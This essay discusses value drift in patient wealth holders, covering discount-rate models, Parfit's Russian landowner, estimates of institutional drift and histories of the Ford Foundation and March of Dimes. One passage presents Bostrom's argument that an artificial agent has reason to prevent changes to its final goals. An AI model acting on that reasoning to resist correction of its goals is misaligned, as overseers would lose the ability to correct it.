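# When Goals Drift but Saving Continues: Value Drift, Patient Wealth and Selection for Accumulation

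## Wealth, patience and purpose

Value drift is a change in the goals of a wealth holder, or of the holder's successors, that the earlier holder would not have endorsed. The term is most common in writing on philanthropy, but the problem can affect any long-term saver, including a person putting money aside for old age, a family with land, a university with an endowment and an artificial agent managing a portfolio. All of them have to wait for what they are saving for, and their goals can change while they wait. Some changes end the saving, as when an heir gets bored and spends everything. Others alter only what the money is finally for, so the wealth can keep growing but no longer serve the founder's purpose.

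This matters in practice for patient philanthropy. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, credits the idea to the economist Philip Trammell and describes it as investing money now to donate it much later, perhaps through a foundation that holds it for a century or more. The founder of such a foundation is betting that people not yet born will want roughly what the founder wanted.

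### Means and ends

A purpose, or terminal goal, is something a holder of wealth values for its own sake and ultimately wants the wealth for. An instrumental goal is something the holder wants only because it helps to achieve another goal. In *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, Aristotle treated wealth as an instrument, calling it "merely useful and for the sake of something else". He also argued that people must want something for its own sake, because if they chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would never end and their desire would be empty.

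Aristotle reported that some people take wealth to be the highest good, and that the same man may give that place to health when he is ill and to wealth when he is poor. Such a man may be mistaken about what is good, but that is a separate question from what he wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) defines intrinsic value as the value a thing has in itself. Money may well have none, but a miser can still want it for its own sake, and that is enough to make it the miser's purpose.

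Money is useful for so many purposes that an observer can infer little about its owner's goals from it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophical paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents, Bostrom (2012) calls the general form of this point instrumental convergence. Certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. For example, someone who wants to cure a disease in 2300 and someone who wants to build a palace then both have reason to buy shares now.

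### Patience and growth

Patience means giving later results nearly the same weight as earlier ones. Economists measure it with a discount rate, δ, the rate at which a result loses weight for each year it is delayed. At a δ of 1%, a benefit a hundred years away counts for about 37% as much as the same benefit today, while at 5% it counts for less than 1%.

A holder's saving rule determines how much it spends and reinvests each year, and patience is one source of that rule. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (Dickens 2020) uses Frank Ramsey's 1928 model, in which a funder with invested capital chooses a spending plan to maximise total benefit over time, discounting future benefit at a rate δ per year. In the simplest version, every doubling of spending adds the same amount of benefit, and the best plan is to spend a share δ of the capital each year. Capital that earns a return r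 then grows at r − δ. With a return of 5%, a funder whose δ is 1% grows richer by 4% a year, and one whose δ is 8% gets poorer by 3%.

Dickens uses δ for more than patience. Ramsey thought it indefensible to care less about a benefit merely because it comes later, but a funder who agrees with him may still have reasons to discount: the economy might collapse, somebody might seize the money, the best opportunities might disappear, or later trustees might want something else. The last of these is value drift. Dickens distinguishes it from seizure but admits that the two can be hard to tell apart in the history of an old institution. Because a perfectly patient founder who fears drift may still decide to spend early, it is clearer to use δ for patience alone and give drift its own rates.

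Small differences in annual growth produce enormous differences in wealth if they last. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, calculate that a dollar invested in American shares at the start of 1900 had grown to $3,296 by the end of 2025, after inflation, at 6.6% a year. A dollar in long-term bonds grew at 1.6% a year to $7.50, so the shareholder ended up with about 440 times as much as the bondholder. A shareholder who withdrew 5% of the capital every year would have finished roughly level with the bondholder. American shares did better than those of developed markets as a whole, which makes 6.6% a poor basis for planning, but compounding works the same way at lower rates.

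Compounding also works the same way whoever is saving. In one of Bouchard's examples, poor households receive $10 billion, invest it at 7% a year and own $8.68 trillion by 2126. A foundation or a dynasty of misers would own exactly as much if it earned the same return and spent nothing.

A foundation can keep saving without being patient. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models how patience affects when private funders of the same public good spend. In its simplest settings, the more patient funders spend nothing early on and leave that to the impatient ones. But a board may also save out of habit, or because it pays to. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, an essay in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, argues that charitable tax subsidies grow more valuable the longer a foundation leaves its assets unspent, and that other legal rules push foundations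 to try to exist forever. A saving rule with that kind of support could outlast both the patience that first produced it and the foundation's purpose.

### Owners that never die

Few of these sums fit within one lifetime. A lineage is a chain of holders through which one stock of wealth passes. The holders may be a person's later selves, heirs, trustees, copies of a software agent, or other successors. English law has long had a convenient form for a lineage in the corporation, which Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) called "a person that never dies". All its members, from the foundation onward, are one person in law, much as the Thames remains the same river while its water changes.

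Blackstone thought that an owner that never dies could still stray from its purpose. He held that a corporation's general duty is to fulfil the purpose for which its founder created it. But it consists of human beings, who are liable to deviate from that purpose, so the law provided for "visitors" with the power to inspect and correct the corporation. For a privately endowed college or hospital, the visitor was the founder or the founder's heirs or assigns. Such oversight helps for a while, but heirs can drift too.

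Some modern evidence supports Blackstone's worry. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* combines data on foundation donors with a large archive of tax returns and finds that a foundation's administrative expenses, relative to its grants, jump by about 12% as soon as its last living donor dies. This looks like managers becoming laxer once no donor is watching. It is weaker evidence that purposes change, because a foundation with higher overheads can still fund what its founder wanted. Older institutions provide examples of larger departures. A reader who commented on Dickens's essay pointed out that many of them have lasted for centuries only through wholesale changes of values, and gave the Catholic Church of the eleventh century and of the twenty-first as an example.

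Replacing the chain of successors with one immortal person would not remove the difficulty. The economist Robin Hanson remarks in *Long Views Are Coming* that "even immortals can prioritize the short run". Long life doesn't keep a person's goals fixed either. Aristotle's man changed his mind about the highest good from one misfortune to the next within a single lifetime.

Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to serve its present goal in the future if it still has that goal. He considers this reason in a sense more fundamental than the reason to stay alive, since an agent that survives with different goals will work for those instead. For software agents that can copy themselves and exchange memories, he suggests that it may sometimes be better to count individuals as "teleological threads", identified by their final values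 rather than their bodies. A lineage, like Blackstone's corporation, follows the wealth, so one lineage can contain several of Bostrom's threads in succession.

Many changes in goals are harmless. An agent that replaces one method with a better one changes an instrumental goal but keeps its purpose. An agent may also have good reason to change a purpose deliberately. In one of Bostrom's cases, an agent adopts keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals. *A model of value drift* uses the term broadly enough to include both growth in wisdom and the erosion of values that people hold dear. On the narrower definition, a change counts as drift only if the earlier holder of the values would not have endorsed it.

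### One fund, four outcomes

Suppose a physician, Clara Wendt, leaves $1 million to a fund whose only purpose is to find a cure for an inherited muscle disease that medicine cannot yet treat. She expects the science to take centuries. In the deed, she instructs the trustees to spend 1% of the capital on research each year, reinvest the rest, and pay out everything once a cure is within reach. The capital earns 5% a year after inflation, so it grows by 4% a year after the research spending. After a hundred years, the trustees hold about $50 million, and a new board takes over.

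The new board may keep or replace Wendt's purpose, and it may keep or abandon her saving rule. The table shows the fund's second century in each of the four cases, assuming that an unfaithful board prefers concert halls and an impatient one spends 8% of the capital a year.

| | Saving rule kept (spends 1% a year) | Saving rule lost (spends 8% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose kept (the cure)** | $625 million goes to research; $2.55 billion remains | $128 million goes to research; $2.4 million remains |
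| **Purpose changed (concert halls)** | $625 million goes to concert halls; $2.55 billion remains | $128 million goes to concert halls; $2.4 million remains |

If the board keeps both the purpose and the saving rule, the fund goes on as Wendt planned. If it keeps the purpose but loses the saving rule, the trustees still care about the disease, but they may have met the patients and decided that people suffering now matter more than people suffering in 2200. They pay for a lot of research in the early decades and have almost nothing left by the end of the century. The trustees have lost the rule if they run down the capital when Wendt would have had them wait, but not if they spend everything once a cure is within reach, as she wanted.

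A board that wants concert halls but still spends only 1% a year has undergone purpose drift, which is value drift that changes the purpose but not the saving rule. The minutes would record no crisis, perhaps because the trustees recruited successors from the city's patrons of music and each new board read the deed a little more loosely. The last board in the table also wants concert halls but wants them soon, so it builds several and the fund dwindles.

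The yearly rate of purpose drift is h. If h is 1%, a fund that still has its original purpose has a 1% chance of losing it this year while continuing to save. The yearly rate at which a lineage loses its saving rule, whatever its purpose by then, is m. Wendt could have tried to lower h by paying for visitors and lawyers, or by writing a stricter deed that ruled out some profitable investments. The guarding cost, k, is the share of wealth or growth that a lineage gives up each year to keep its successors loyal to the purpose.

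### Two standpoints

Wendt and an accountant would rank the four boards differently. Wendt would count any change of purpose that she would not have endorsed as a loss, and growth in the fund would not make up for it. She would prefer the impatient board that still wanted the cure to the thrifty one that wanted concert halls, because $128 million of research is better than none. An accountant ranking them by wealth would prefer the thrifty board, which had $2.55 billion to the impatient board's $2.4 million.

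Wendt's loss may not be total. Dickens observes that if humanity survives, a philanthropist's values may eventually be realised without the philanthropist's money, and somebody else may cure the disease. But if the board had turned to something she hated, the result would have been worse than a total loss, and she would have wanted the board to be as wasteful as possible.

Selection on wealth is the process by which holders whose wealth grows faster come to own a larger share of the total, whatever they want it for. Someone who followed only those shares would see no difference between the faithful board and the thrifty builders of concert halls. They would notice a change in the saving rule within a few years, but would never notice a change of purpose unless it also affected returns or spending, as a guarding cost does. If the trustees found a cure within reach in year 150 and spent everything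 on it, Wendt would have got all she wanted, but her lineage's share of the world's wealth would have fallen to zero, just as if the trustees had lost the money.

Hanson expects competition to favour organisations that take a long view. He mostly welcomes this, because hardly anyone now looks after the distant future, but he is somewhat uneasy that their preferences might conflict with those of the people alive at the time. He suggests that one way to get them would be to let investment organisations reinvest all their assets, and to select those that grow their assets best. This process would test saving rules severely, but it is much less clear how it would affect purposes, and in particular whether competition over long periods favours lineages whose only stable value is accumulation.

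That question has two readings.

Accumulation is the only trait that stays constant while purposes change. A historian who checked on Wendt's fund once a century might find trustees devoted to the cure, then to music, then to a religious order. Every board would be reinvesting 99% of the capital, and each would sincerely regard the money as a means to its purpose.

(b) The holders become pure accumulators, meaning that they value having or gaining resources only for its own sake. At some point, a board takes over that would not know what to spend the money on and is not bothered by that.

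The account books could be identical in the two cases for centuries. The difference would appear if the trustees could fully achieve their current purpose by spending the whole fund. Trustees who fit (a) would at least be tempted, while pure accumulators would regard it only as an expense.

The readings can also have different answers. Reading (a) requires only that purposes change more easily than saving rules do. Reading (b) requires that something turn a means into an end, and that pure accumulators then either do better than patient holders who still want the money for something or at least persist alongside them. A lineage could fit (a) for a thousand years without a single trustee who fits (b). A board of pure accumulators could also appear in a world where (a) is false, and later be replaced by people with plans for the money.

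## When a change of goals amounts to a change of owner

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever wants to revoke it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard the man who asks for her consent as only his "corrupted later self".

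In middle age he does ask. Most people think that someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise made to him, whatever it said. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. A smoker who begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to keep from him is different, because addiction clouds his judgement. Since the Russian's judgement is clear, if his wife is still bound, it must be because the man asking is in some sense not the man she made the promise to.

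The estate has had the same heir throughout, but if the landowner got his way, the young man would lose everything he wanted the land for, just as if a stranger had inherited it. A founder is in the same position when the trustees change their purpose.

### Is he a different man?

On Parfit's view, a chain of memories, intentions and character traits holds a person together over time, and these connections can be stronger or weaker. He thinks there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins. Someone could abuse this by claiming that only his past self robbed the bank this morning, and nobody would believe him. But the wife may sincerely find that she can describe her own life more accurately if she divides her husband's life into two selves, much as a historian of Russia separates the Empire from the Soviet Union.

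Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the young man breaks the rule his wife relies on. If promises attach to selves, and each self can bind only itself, the young man has no right to sign away land that will belong to a later self. Beck adds that twenty years weaken the wife's connection to her earlier self as much as the husband's to his, so if he has become a new man, she may be a new woman whom the promise doesn't bind. Even their marriage is in doubt, since on this view the man she made her vows to has in effect died.

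These objections count more against Parfit's verdict on promises than against a founder like Clara Wendt, who left $1 million to find a cure for a muscle disease. She owned the money when she signed it over to her trustees, who had no prior claim to it, so she was not disposing of anyone else's inheritance. The point about the wife should worry her more, because the wife is the Russian's safeguard, and people who serve as safeguards can change over the same decades as the holder they are watching.

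Wendt does not need to settle the metaphysics. Beck notes that the landowner still has many of his old memories, traits and projects, and may therefore keep some right to release his wife. But this makes no difference to the peasants. A founder needs to know whether the people who control the wealth in a given year will use it for her purpose. She can trust it to a stranger who shares that purpose, but not to an older self who has stopped caring about it.

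### Learning and losing one's way

The Russian might come to regret his document because it blocks every change of mind, including those he would have welcomed. Suppose he discovers at forty that small plots leave the peasants hungry and that a cooperative estate would feed them better. He would then want to revoke the document for the sake of his old ideals. This is only a change of means, but a change of purpose can be welcome too. After years of reading and argument, he might conclude that he owes as much to the landless poor in the towns as to the peasants, and his younger self might have agreed if he had heard the same arguments.

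There is a good case for calling such changes growth. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to …* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020), Trammell argues that people looking back over the past thousand years tend to think money would do more good in the hands of thoughtful donors today than it did at the time. By the same reasoning, today's donors should expect their successors to do better than they do. A donor two centuries ago knew nothing about germs. The Rhodes Scholarships were originally closed to women, and few people now wish the trustees had kept that rule.

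The argument is stronger for changes in factual belief than for changes in purpose. Anyone looking back would approve of the changes that led to their own values, whether those changes were progress or drift. A donor from 1820 would probably accept bed nets once he saw fewer children dying of malaria, but it is less clear that he would accept all of a modern foundation's causes.

A reasonable test is whether the earlier holder would have agreed to the change if she had known what the later holder knows and had time to think about it. Nobody can carry out this test, because the founder is usually dead and a board that has drifted will sincerely believe that its goals changed because it learned something. The result would also depend on who explained the new facts to the founder, since a sufficiently eloquent trustee could persuade her to accept many changes.

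The founder cannot solve the problem by listing the acceptable changes beforehand. Parfit points out that someone who expects to grow wiser should give their future values more weight than their present ones, because the future values will be better justified. But if they can predict a particular change and already think the later view is better, they have in effect changed their mind. At most, the founder can endorse in advance a way of reaching conclusions, such as open argument among people who care about the disease, without knowing what they will conclude. She may also expect values to get worse over time. Parfit remarks that many poets make worse and worse selections in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*, and he sees no general reason to expect either wisdom or decline.

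Goals can change without any mistake or dishonesty. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this whether or not the desire lasted. He lost the desire without ever deciding that poetry was less worthwhile. In another of his cases, a man pays for fifty years into a fund to save Venice, then stops caring about the city when a new passion takes hold of him. Parfit finds it hard to believe that the man still has a reason to pay. But for those fifty years the man wanted Venice saved even if he later stopped caring, and from that earlier standpoint the change is a loss. A board's goals can drift in the same way, which is one reason why drift is so hard to see coming.

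How much a saver should fear such changes depends on what the saving is for. Parfit quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If he treats both sets of values as mere preferences, he should save something for his older self, and he will lose nothing when his tastes change. But if he finds the later values worthless, any money he saves will go to someone he doesn't want to help.

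### Drift as a death rate

Suppose that a faithful fund has a constant annual rate h of purpose drift, and that its wealth is worth nothing to the founder after the drift occurs. If boards change their funds' purposes at a rate of 1% a year and she would have approved of half the changes, h is 0.5% a year.

Drift then affects the founder's plans exactly as the risk of death affects the plans of a saver with no heirs. Menahem Yaari showed in 1965 that such a saver, without access to insurance, should discount each future year for the chance that he will not live to see it, on top of any impatience. Olivier Blanchard's 1985 model made the risk of death the same every year. The founder weights a benefit t years away by e^(−δt) because of impatience, and the chance that the fund is still faithful by then is e^(−ht). The product is e^(−(δ+h)t), so h adds to her discount rate.

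How far this changes her spending depends on η, which measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. When spending rises by 1%, the benefit of another dollar falls by about η%. Consider a dollar that she could spend this year or next. If she waits, it earns r, but she discounts the result by δ + h, so waiting gains her r − δ − h. As she moves more dollars into next year, spending there rises and each additional dollar does less good. She should stop when spending grows just fast enough to cancel the gain from waiting, which happens when ηg = r − δ − h. Her planned spending therefore grows at

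g = (r − δ − h) / η

and each year she spends a share r − g of the capital.

In this example, the return is 5%, δ is 1% and h is 0.5%. If η is 1, as in the simple model behind Wendt's original plan, h lowers the growth of spending from 4% to 3.5% a year and raises the share of capital the fund spends each year from 1% to 1.5%. On $1 million, first-year spending rises from $10,000 to $15,000. If η is 2, growth falls from 2% to 1.75% and first-year spending rises from $30,000 to $32,500. The founder with an η of 2 reacts less because she dislikes uneven spending and was already spending much more at the start.

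A founder who foresees drift spends sooner because a later board cannot redirect money already spent on research. With η at 1, her yearly research budget is above the original plan's for a little over eighty years and below it after that. The earlier spending leaves the fund with about $31 million after a century instead of $50 million, which could be a serious disadvantage if it has to compete with funds whose owners spend more slowly.

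The formula assumes that drift destroys all the value, but this is easy to change. If Wendt thought a drifted board's spending would do half as much good as a faithful board's, she should start by adding only half of h. If she thought it would do as much harm as a faithful board's spending did good, she should start by adding twice h, and she would want the fund empty by the time the chance that it had drifted reached 50%, which takes about 140 years at 0.5% a year.

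Uncertainty about h favours waiting. Trammell suggests trying drift rates of 0.1% and 2%. Suppose a founder thinks these equally likely. The average rate is 1.05%, and a fund drifting at that rate would have a 12% chance of being faithful after two centuries. But her fund has an 82% chance if the low rate is right and a 2% chance if the high rate is right, which averages to 42%. As Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues, investing can keep a lot of expected value because the true rate might be quite low. He also concedes that drift acts as an "effective impatience rate", and that his argument for waiting fails if this rate exceeds the impatience of ordinary savers.

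### Where the numbers come from

Trammell's own, very tentative estimate of the combined rate of expropriation and value drift for long-lived institutions is 0.5% a year. He based it on a cursory look at foundations and other institutions from the past thousand years, mostly the last few hundred, that explicitly aimed to last and had fairly well-defined values. They tended to go about 200 years before he would say they had drifted, which works out to one failure per 200 years, or 0.5% a year.

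This is a weak basis for a plan lasting centuries. Trammell had not written up the cases, and he left out family trusts, which had done badly, because he thought a large modern foundation would not resemble them. Institutions that failed early are also less likely to have left a history for him to study. The estimated rate depends on what the 200 years measures. If it is the average lifespan, a constant risk of 0.5% a year fits, but if it is the age by which half of the institutions had drifted, the rate is 0.35%.

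Trammell also had trouble deciding what the founders wanted. ScotsCare, a charity about four centuries old, exists to help poor Scots in London. He cannot tell whether its founder cared about Scots in particular or had merely noticed an urgent problem of the day. If the trustees started helping poor Londoners from everywhere, that would be drift if the founder cared about Scots in particular, but otherwise it would be a sensible way to carry out his wishes.

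Dickens's table also gives 0.5% for institutions, but this is hardly independent evidence, because it relies on Trammell's remark and on an estimate that nations have a 0.5% chance each year of ceasing to exist. That estimate is a poor guide to how often charities change their purposes, since a charity's purposes might survive a revolution or change completely during a century of peace.

Dickens puts the rate for individuals at about 10% a year, based on evidence about people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. About 40% of people who signed Giving What We Can's donation pledge did not report keeping it, though some may have kept it without reporting. An analysis of the movement's surveys suggested that about 60% of participants remained after four or five years, and a poll of one person's contacts found that 45% remained after five. The last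 two figures imply yearly losses of roughly 10–12% and 15%, so 10% is at the low end of this evidence.

Those surveys measured something rather different from h, because they count anyone who stops answering or stops giving as having left. A person who stops answering may still be giving. Someone who stops giving and starts saving harder for a house has kept the saving rule and changed its purpose, while someone who stops giving in order to travel may have lost both.

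Sceptics about perpetual charities think 0.5% a year is far too low. They start from an estimate that 99% of businesses and other organisations die within a century, or about 4.5% a year. They point to the endowed temples and hospitals of the Greco-Roman world, none of which are known to survive, and to the Buddhist institutions of India. Their favourite example is the waqf, a charitable endowment under Islamic law whose mission is supposed to be permanent. Founders set up many thousands, and very few survive.

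Trammell reads the same history more hopefully. He notes that waqfs came to own between 10% and 30% of the economy in Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire, and he thinks they carried out their missions well enough until expropriation or the First World War ended them. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) adds that the closures were not independent, because one conquest can destroy every endowment in a region. If such a wave of closures has a 0.5% chance of occurring each year, any given waqf has only a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years, and an observer could easily find that none of a great many waqfs had survived.

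He is right that a thousand endowments lost in one conquest are closer to one observation than to a thousand. The record is therefore compatible with a low rate, but it doesn't make a low rate likely, and it covers several empires and more than one kind of catastrophe. His point is also little comfort to a founder, who loses the same money whether or not other endowments are lost with hers.

Robert Wiblin, one of Trammell's interviewers, goes further, saying that analyses of perpetual foundations typically expect at least 90% of them, and perhaps more than 99%, to achieve next to nothing. As with start-ups, the one in a hundred that succeeds is supposed to make up for the rest. Whether it does depends on how long it has to grow. At 5% a year, a dollar becomes about $131 in a century, so if one fund in a hundred survives that long, the average result is $1.31 for each dollar invested. That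 is a poor return over a hundred years, and it is worse if the surviving fund's last million dollars does less good than its first.

The table shows how much turns on the choice of rate, again with a return of 5% and a δ of 1%.

| Yearly risk of losing the wealth to the purpose | Share spent each year, η = 1 | Growth of spending, η = 1 | Share spent each year, η = 2 | Growth of spending, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
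| None | 1% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| 0.5% (Trammell's institutions) | 1.5% | 3.5% | 3.25% | 1.75% |
| 4.5% (99% fail in a century) | 5.5% | −0.5% | 5.25% | −0.25% |
| 10% (Dickens's individuals) | 11% | −6% | 8% | −3% |

If the rate is above 4%, the founder should plan for spending to shrink over time. The sceptics' figure is just above 4% and Trammell's is far below it, so whether she should build up a fortune at all depends on which figure is right.

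More recent work has not narrowed the range much. Dickens later tried to infer the right discount rate from market returns and the behaviour of large endowments such as Harvard's, and concluded that it could not be done well. In the comments on *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard objects to choosing 0.5% over 0.05% or 5% by intuition, and would stop an argument, or at least slow it down, wherever it depends on an unknowable number. Bouchard notes that in one forecasting exercise, a small change in the wording of a question shifted people's answers by a factor of 750,000.

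The complaint about false precision is fair, but a founder has to choose a number. If she spends 1% a year when her δ is 1% and her η is 1, she is acting as though h were zero. Bouchard also guesses there is about a 100% chance that governments would outlaw patient foundations that tried to grow as large as the arithmetic allows. She would probably do better to try several rates and see which decisions make sense at all of them.

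### Three ways to lose a fund

All the institutional figures mix closure, seizure and change of purpose. The waqfs mostly illustrate seizure and the businesses closure. Trammell's example of medieval religious orders is the clearest case of purpose drift. The orders began with serious vows of poverty but had palaces 200 years later. Reformers then broke away to restore the old simplicity, but the money stayed with the order they had left.

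Combining these cases in one rate does little harm to a founder deciding how fast to spend, because she loses the wealth in any of them. The main exception is a board that keeps her purpose but spends too fast, since it still buys some of what she wanted. But the combined rate is useless for working out who will own the world's wealth later. At 0.5% a year, about 39% of funds fail their founders within a century. If governments seized those funds, their lineages have ended, but if the boards changed the funds' purposes and kept saving, only the founders have a reason to call them failures, and the funds are still growing.

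To measure h separately, a historian would need a list of every endowment founded in some place and period, including those that vanished within a decade. The founding deeds would show what each one was for, and the accounts, sampled perhaps every ten years, would show what it was spending on and whether its capital was growing. Several readers would have to judge independently which endowments had changed purpose and which changes the founder might have endorsed. They would surely disagree about what some founders might have endorsed.

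Suppose that 1,000 endowments operated faithfully for a combined 80,000 years, and that 200 of them kept accumulating but changed to a purpose their founders would have rejected. Then h is 200 divided by 80,000, or 0.25% a year. The historian would calculate separate rates for seizures and for losses of the saving rule from the same 80,000 years. Funds destroyed by the same revolution would have to be treated as a cluster, or the result would look far more certain than it was. Dickens knew of no detailed investigation of how often institutions fail, let alone one that separated the causes.

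### Giving early

The simplest remedy is to give the money away before anyone's purpose can change. The Russian does this with his document, which hands the estates to the peasants as soon as he inherits, rather than leaving his older self to manage them on the peasants' behalf.

Giving early works best when good uses for the money already exist. Bouchard compares giving $10 billion to effective charities now, which would save about 1.8 million lives, with investing it for a century until it reaches $8.68 trillion, as in the example of the poor households. If today's poorest countries had by then become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the money would save fewer than 1.2 million lives. At a drift rate of 0.5%, the expected number falls to about 700,000. As Bouchard admits, the comparison depends heavily on how fast poor countries grow, but drift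 reduces the value of waiting at any growth rate.

Wendt's case is harder because medicine cannot yet treat her disease, and research might achieve little until other sciences advance. If she spends everything now, she avoids drift but may buy almost nothing. She could instead pay for things that will keep their value without a loyal board, such as published data on the disease or the training of scientists, though the scientists' goals may drift too.

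### Spreading the money

Alternatively, she could divide the fund among several holders who share her purpose. At a drift rate of 0.5% a year, one holder has a 39% chance of drifting within a century. If ten holders drift independently, the chance that all ten drift in that time is less than one in 10,000.

This doesn't make any of the holders more loyal. On average, 61% of them will still be faithful after a century, whether there are ten or a thousand. But it replaces a gamble on the whole fortune with a steady loss. With many independent holders, Wendt can count on losing about 0.5% of the remaining faithful money each year, which is like earning 4.5% instead of 5%. She no longer needs to add h to her discount rate. If η is 1, her holders can go back to spending 1% of their capital a year. If η is 2, they should spend 2.75%, slightly less than the 3% she would have chosen without drift,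 because they need to save a little more to make up for the loss.

She might do better still if drifting holders had to hand their money to faithful ones. Yaari's savers could do something similar with annuities: an insurer pays them a higher return while they live and keeps their wealth when they die. If the transfers always worked, the faithful funds would earn r + h, the two effects of drift would cancel and planned spending would again grow at (r − δ)/η. But somebody would have to notice the drift and prove it, and both would cost money.

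Both schemes fail if the holders drift together. Suppose that 0.3 of the 0.5 percentage points come from changes that affect every holder at once, such as a new intellectual fashion or a change in the law, and only 0.2 points are independent. The chance that no faithful holder remains after a century is then about 26%, whether Wendt uses ten holders or a thousand.

Trammell would like to see a community of philanthropists with separate funds who know the arguments about timing and coordinate their spending around them. He thinks this would be more likely to last than one enormous fund with a rich person's name on it. He may well be right about the risk of seizure, but the arrangement is less reassuring about drift, because people who read the same arguments and plan together are likely to change their minds together.

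## How wealth keeps growing after its purpose has been replaced

A foundation acts through its staff, and a growing one has to keep hiring. The founder picks the first staff, but later staff come from whoever has the right training and wants the job, and they have their own ideas about what the money should do. Unless the foundation is exceptionally good at choosing recruits, its values will move toward those of the pool it hires from, even if nobody proposes a change of purpose.

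Suppose Clara Wendt's fund grows its staff by 4% a year, in line with its capital, and 6% of the staff leave each year. About a tenth of the staff are then new every year. Wendt's first employees care much more about her muscle disease than the typical medical administrator does. If the fund hired at random from all medical administrators, that difference would shrink by about 10% a year and would halve within seven years.

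Careful hiring slows the change, but how much it helps depends on what recruiters compare candidates with. Suppose they look for people like themselves, and each year's recruits have 80% of the current staff's extra concern for the disease. This extra concern then shrinks by 2% a year, and only about 13% of it remains after a century. If they instead compare candidates with Wendt's deed, and each year's recruits have 80% of the concern that her first employees had, the staff settle at that level. Boards probably look more for people like the current staff, since it is easier to judge whether a candidate would fit in than whether a dead founder would have approved. Both calculations assume that the values of the candidate pool stay the same for a century, which they won't.

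New staff hired from finance or other foundations may change what an endowment is for but leave its spending rate alone, because they tend to think it normal for an endowment to last.

### The Ford Foundation

A vague charter makes drift easier because it has few terms for a new board to violate. Edsel Ford, the son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000 for "scientific, educational, and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare". Ford and Walker recount in *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended …* that bequests from Edsel and Henry then made it the largest foundation in the world. If the heirs had inherited the company shares instead, they would have owed more than $300 million in tax and would have had to sell so many shares that they lost control of the company. Keeping that control may have been one of the foundation's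 original purposes, though the charter didn't mention it.

Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, appointed a committee to write a fuller statement of the foundation's mission, the Gaither Report, and then helped recruit a larger board. Fleishman (2018), in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation*, quotes a 1973 interview in which Ford still thought the report was good but blamed himself for what followed: "We lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board".

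Ford resigned in December 1976. In his letter, he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism", a phrase he expected to shock many professional philanthropists. The Capital Research Center, a conservative critic of foundations, reproduces parts of the letter. The press concentrated on that remark, but Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* notes several other grievances in the letter, including that the foundation had half its former income and was still working on as many problems as it had ten or fifteen years earlier. According to Stars and Stripes (1977), the staff discussed the letter widely, but it had no lasting impact, and many of them thought Ford should have stayed on the board if he felt so strongly.

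Fleishman, a professor of law and public policy, rejects the usual moral of this story. He argues that the foundation cannot have departed from its donors' intent because the donors never set down any concrete intent, and that Henry Ford II had a leading part in choosing its senior officers. This is a good answer to the charge that the trustees disobeyed their instructions, but the purpose may still have drifted. A founder can want something without writing it down, though nobody can then prove that the trustees abandoned it. Henry Ford was an arch-conservative and would probably have disliked many of the foundation's later grants. It is harder to guess what Edsel, who signed the charter, would have thought.

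The endowment survived all of this. Ford and Walker put the foundation's total giving at about $80 billion in today's money, and it still has $16 billion. Henry Ford II's complaint about income suggests that the endowment did poorly for a time before he resigned, so the trustees preserved it but didn't always make it grow. In 2019 they appointed his grandson, Henry Ford III, who became the first family member on the board since that resignation.

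### Purposes that run out

Some purposes end because they are achieved. In the encyclopedia article *Voluntary Associations*, the sociologist David Sills describes what Peter Blau called the "succession of goals". Blau studied two government agencies in the 1950s and found that they moved on to new goals as they achieved the old ones. He thought an organisation had to do this to motivate its members and justify its existence.

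Sills studied a charity in that position. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. His associate Basil O'Connor ran it and built a network of 3,100 local chapters, staffed almost entirely by volunteers. By 1958, according to Time's *Medicine*, the foundation had raised $560 million, nearly all of it through its annual March of Dimes appeal, and had spent $34 million on the research that led to the Salk vaccine, among other things.

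The polio vaccine was declared a success on 12 April 1955. When reporters asked what the foundation would do next, O'Connor said it was considering mental health. In an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006), the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled urging him to choose mental health and being disappointed when he chose arthritis and birth defects instead. According to the charity's own history on the March of Dimes website, he had been preparing the next move for five years, and the foundation used opinion polls to help it choose. He announced the birth defects mission in July 1958. The foundation already had its chapters and fundraising when it looked for a new use for them.

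The March of Dimes had little choice about looking for a new purpose after the polio vaccine. *The March of Dimes Foundation*, an article from Arizona State University, reports that donations to the polio programme shrank once the vaccine existed, leaving the chapters short of money. Baghdady and Maddock (2008), in *Marching to a Different Mission*, found that the foundation lost donors, volunteers and public support when it first broadened its mission, then recovered after narrowing its focus to birth defects. It later took on premature birth as well. A board with a large endowment has much more freedom to choose a new purpose than a charity that has to raise money every year, whose donors may stop giving if they don't support the change.

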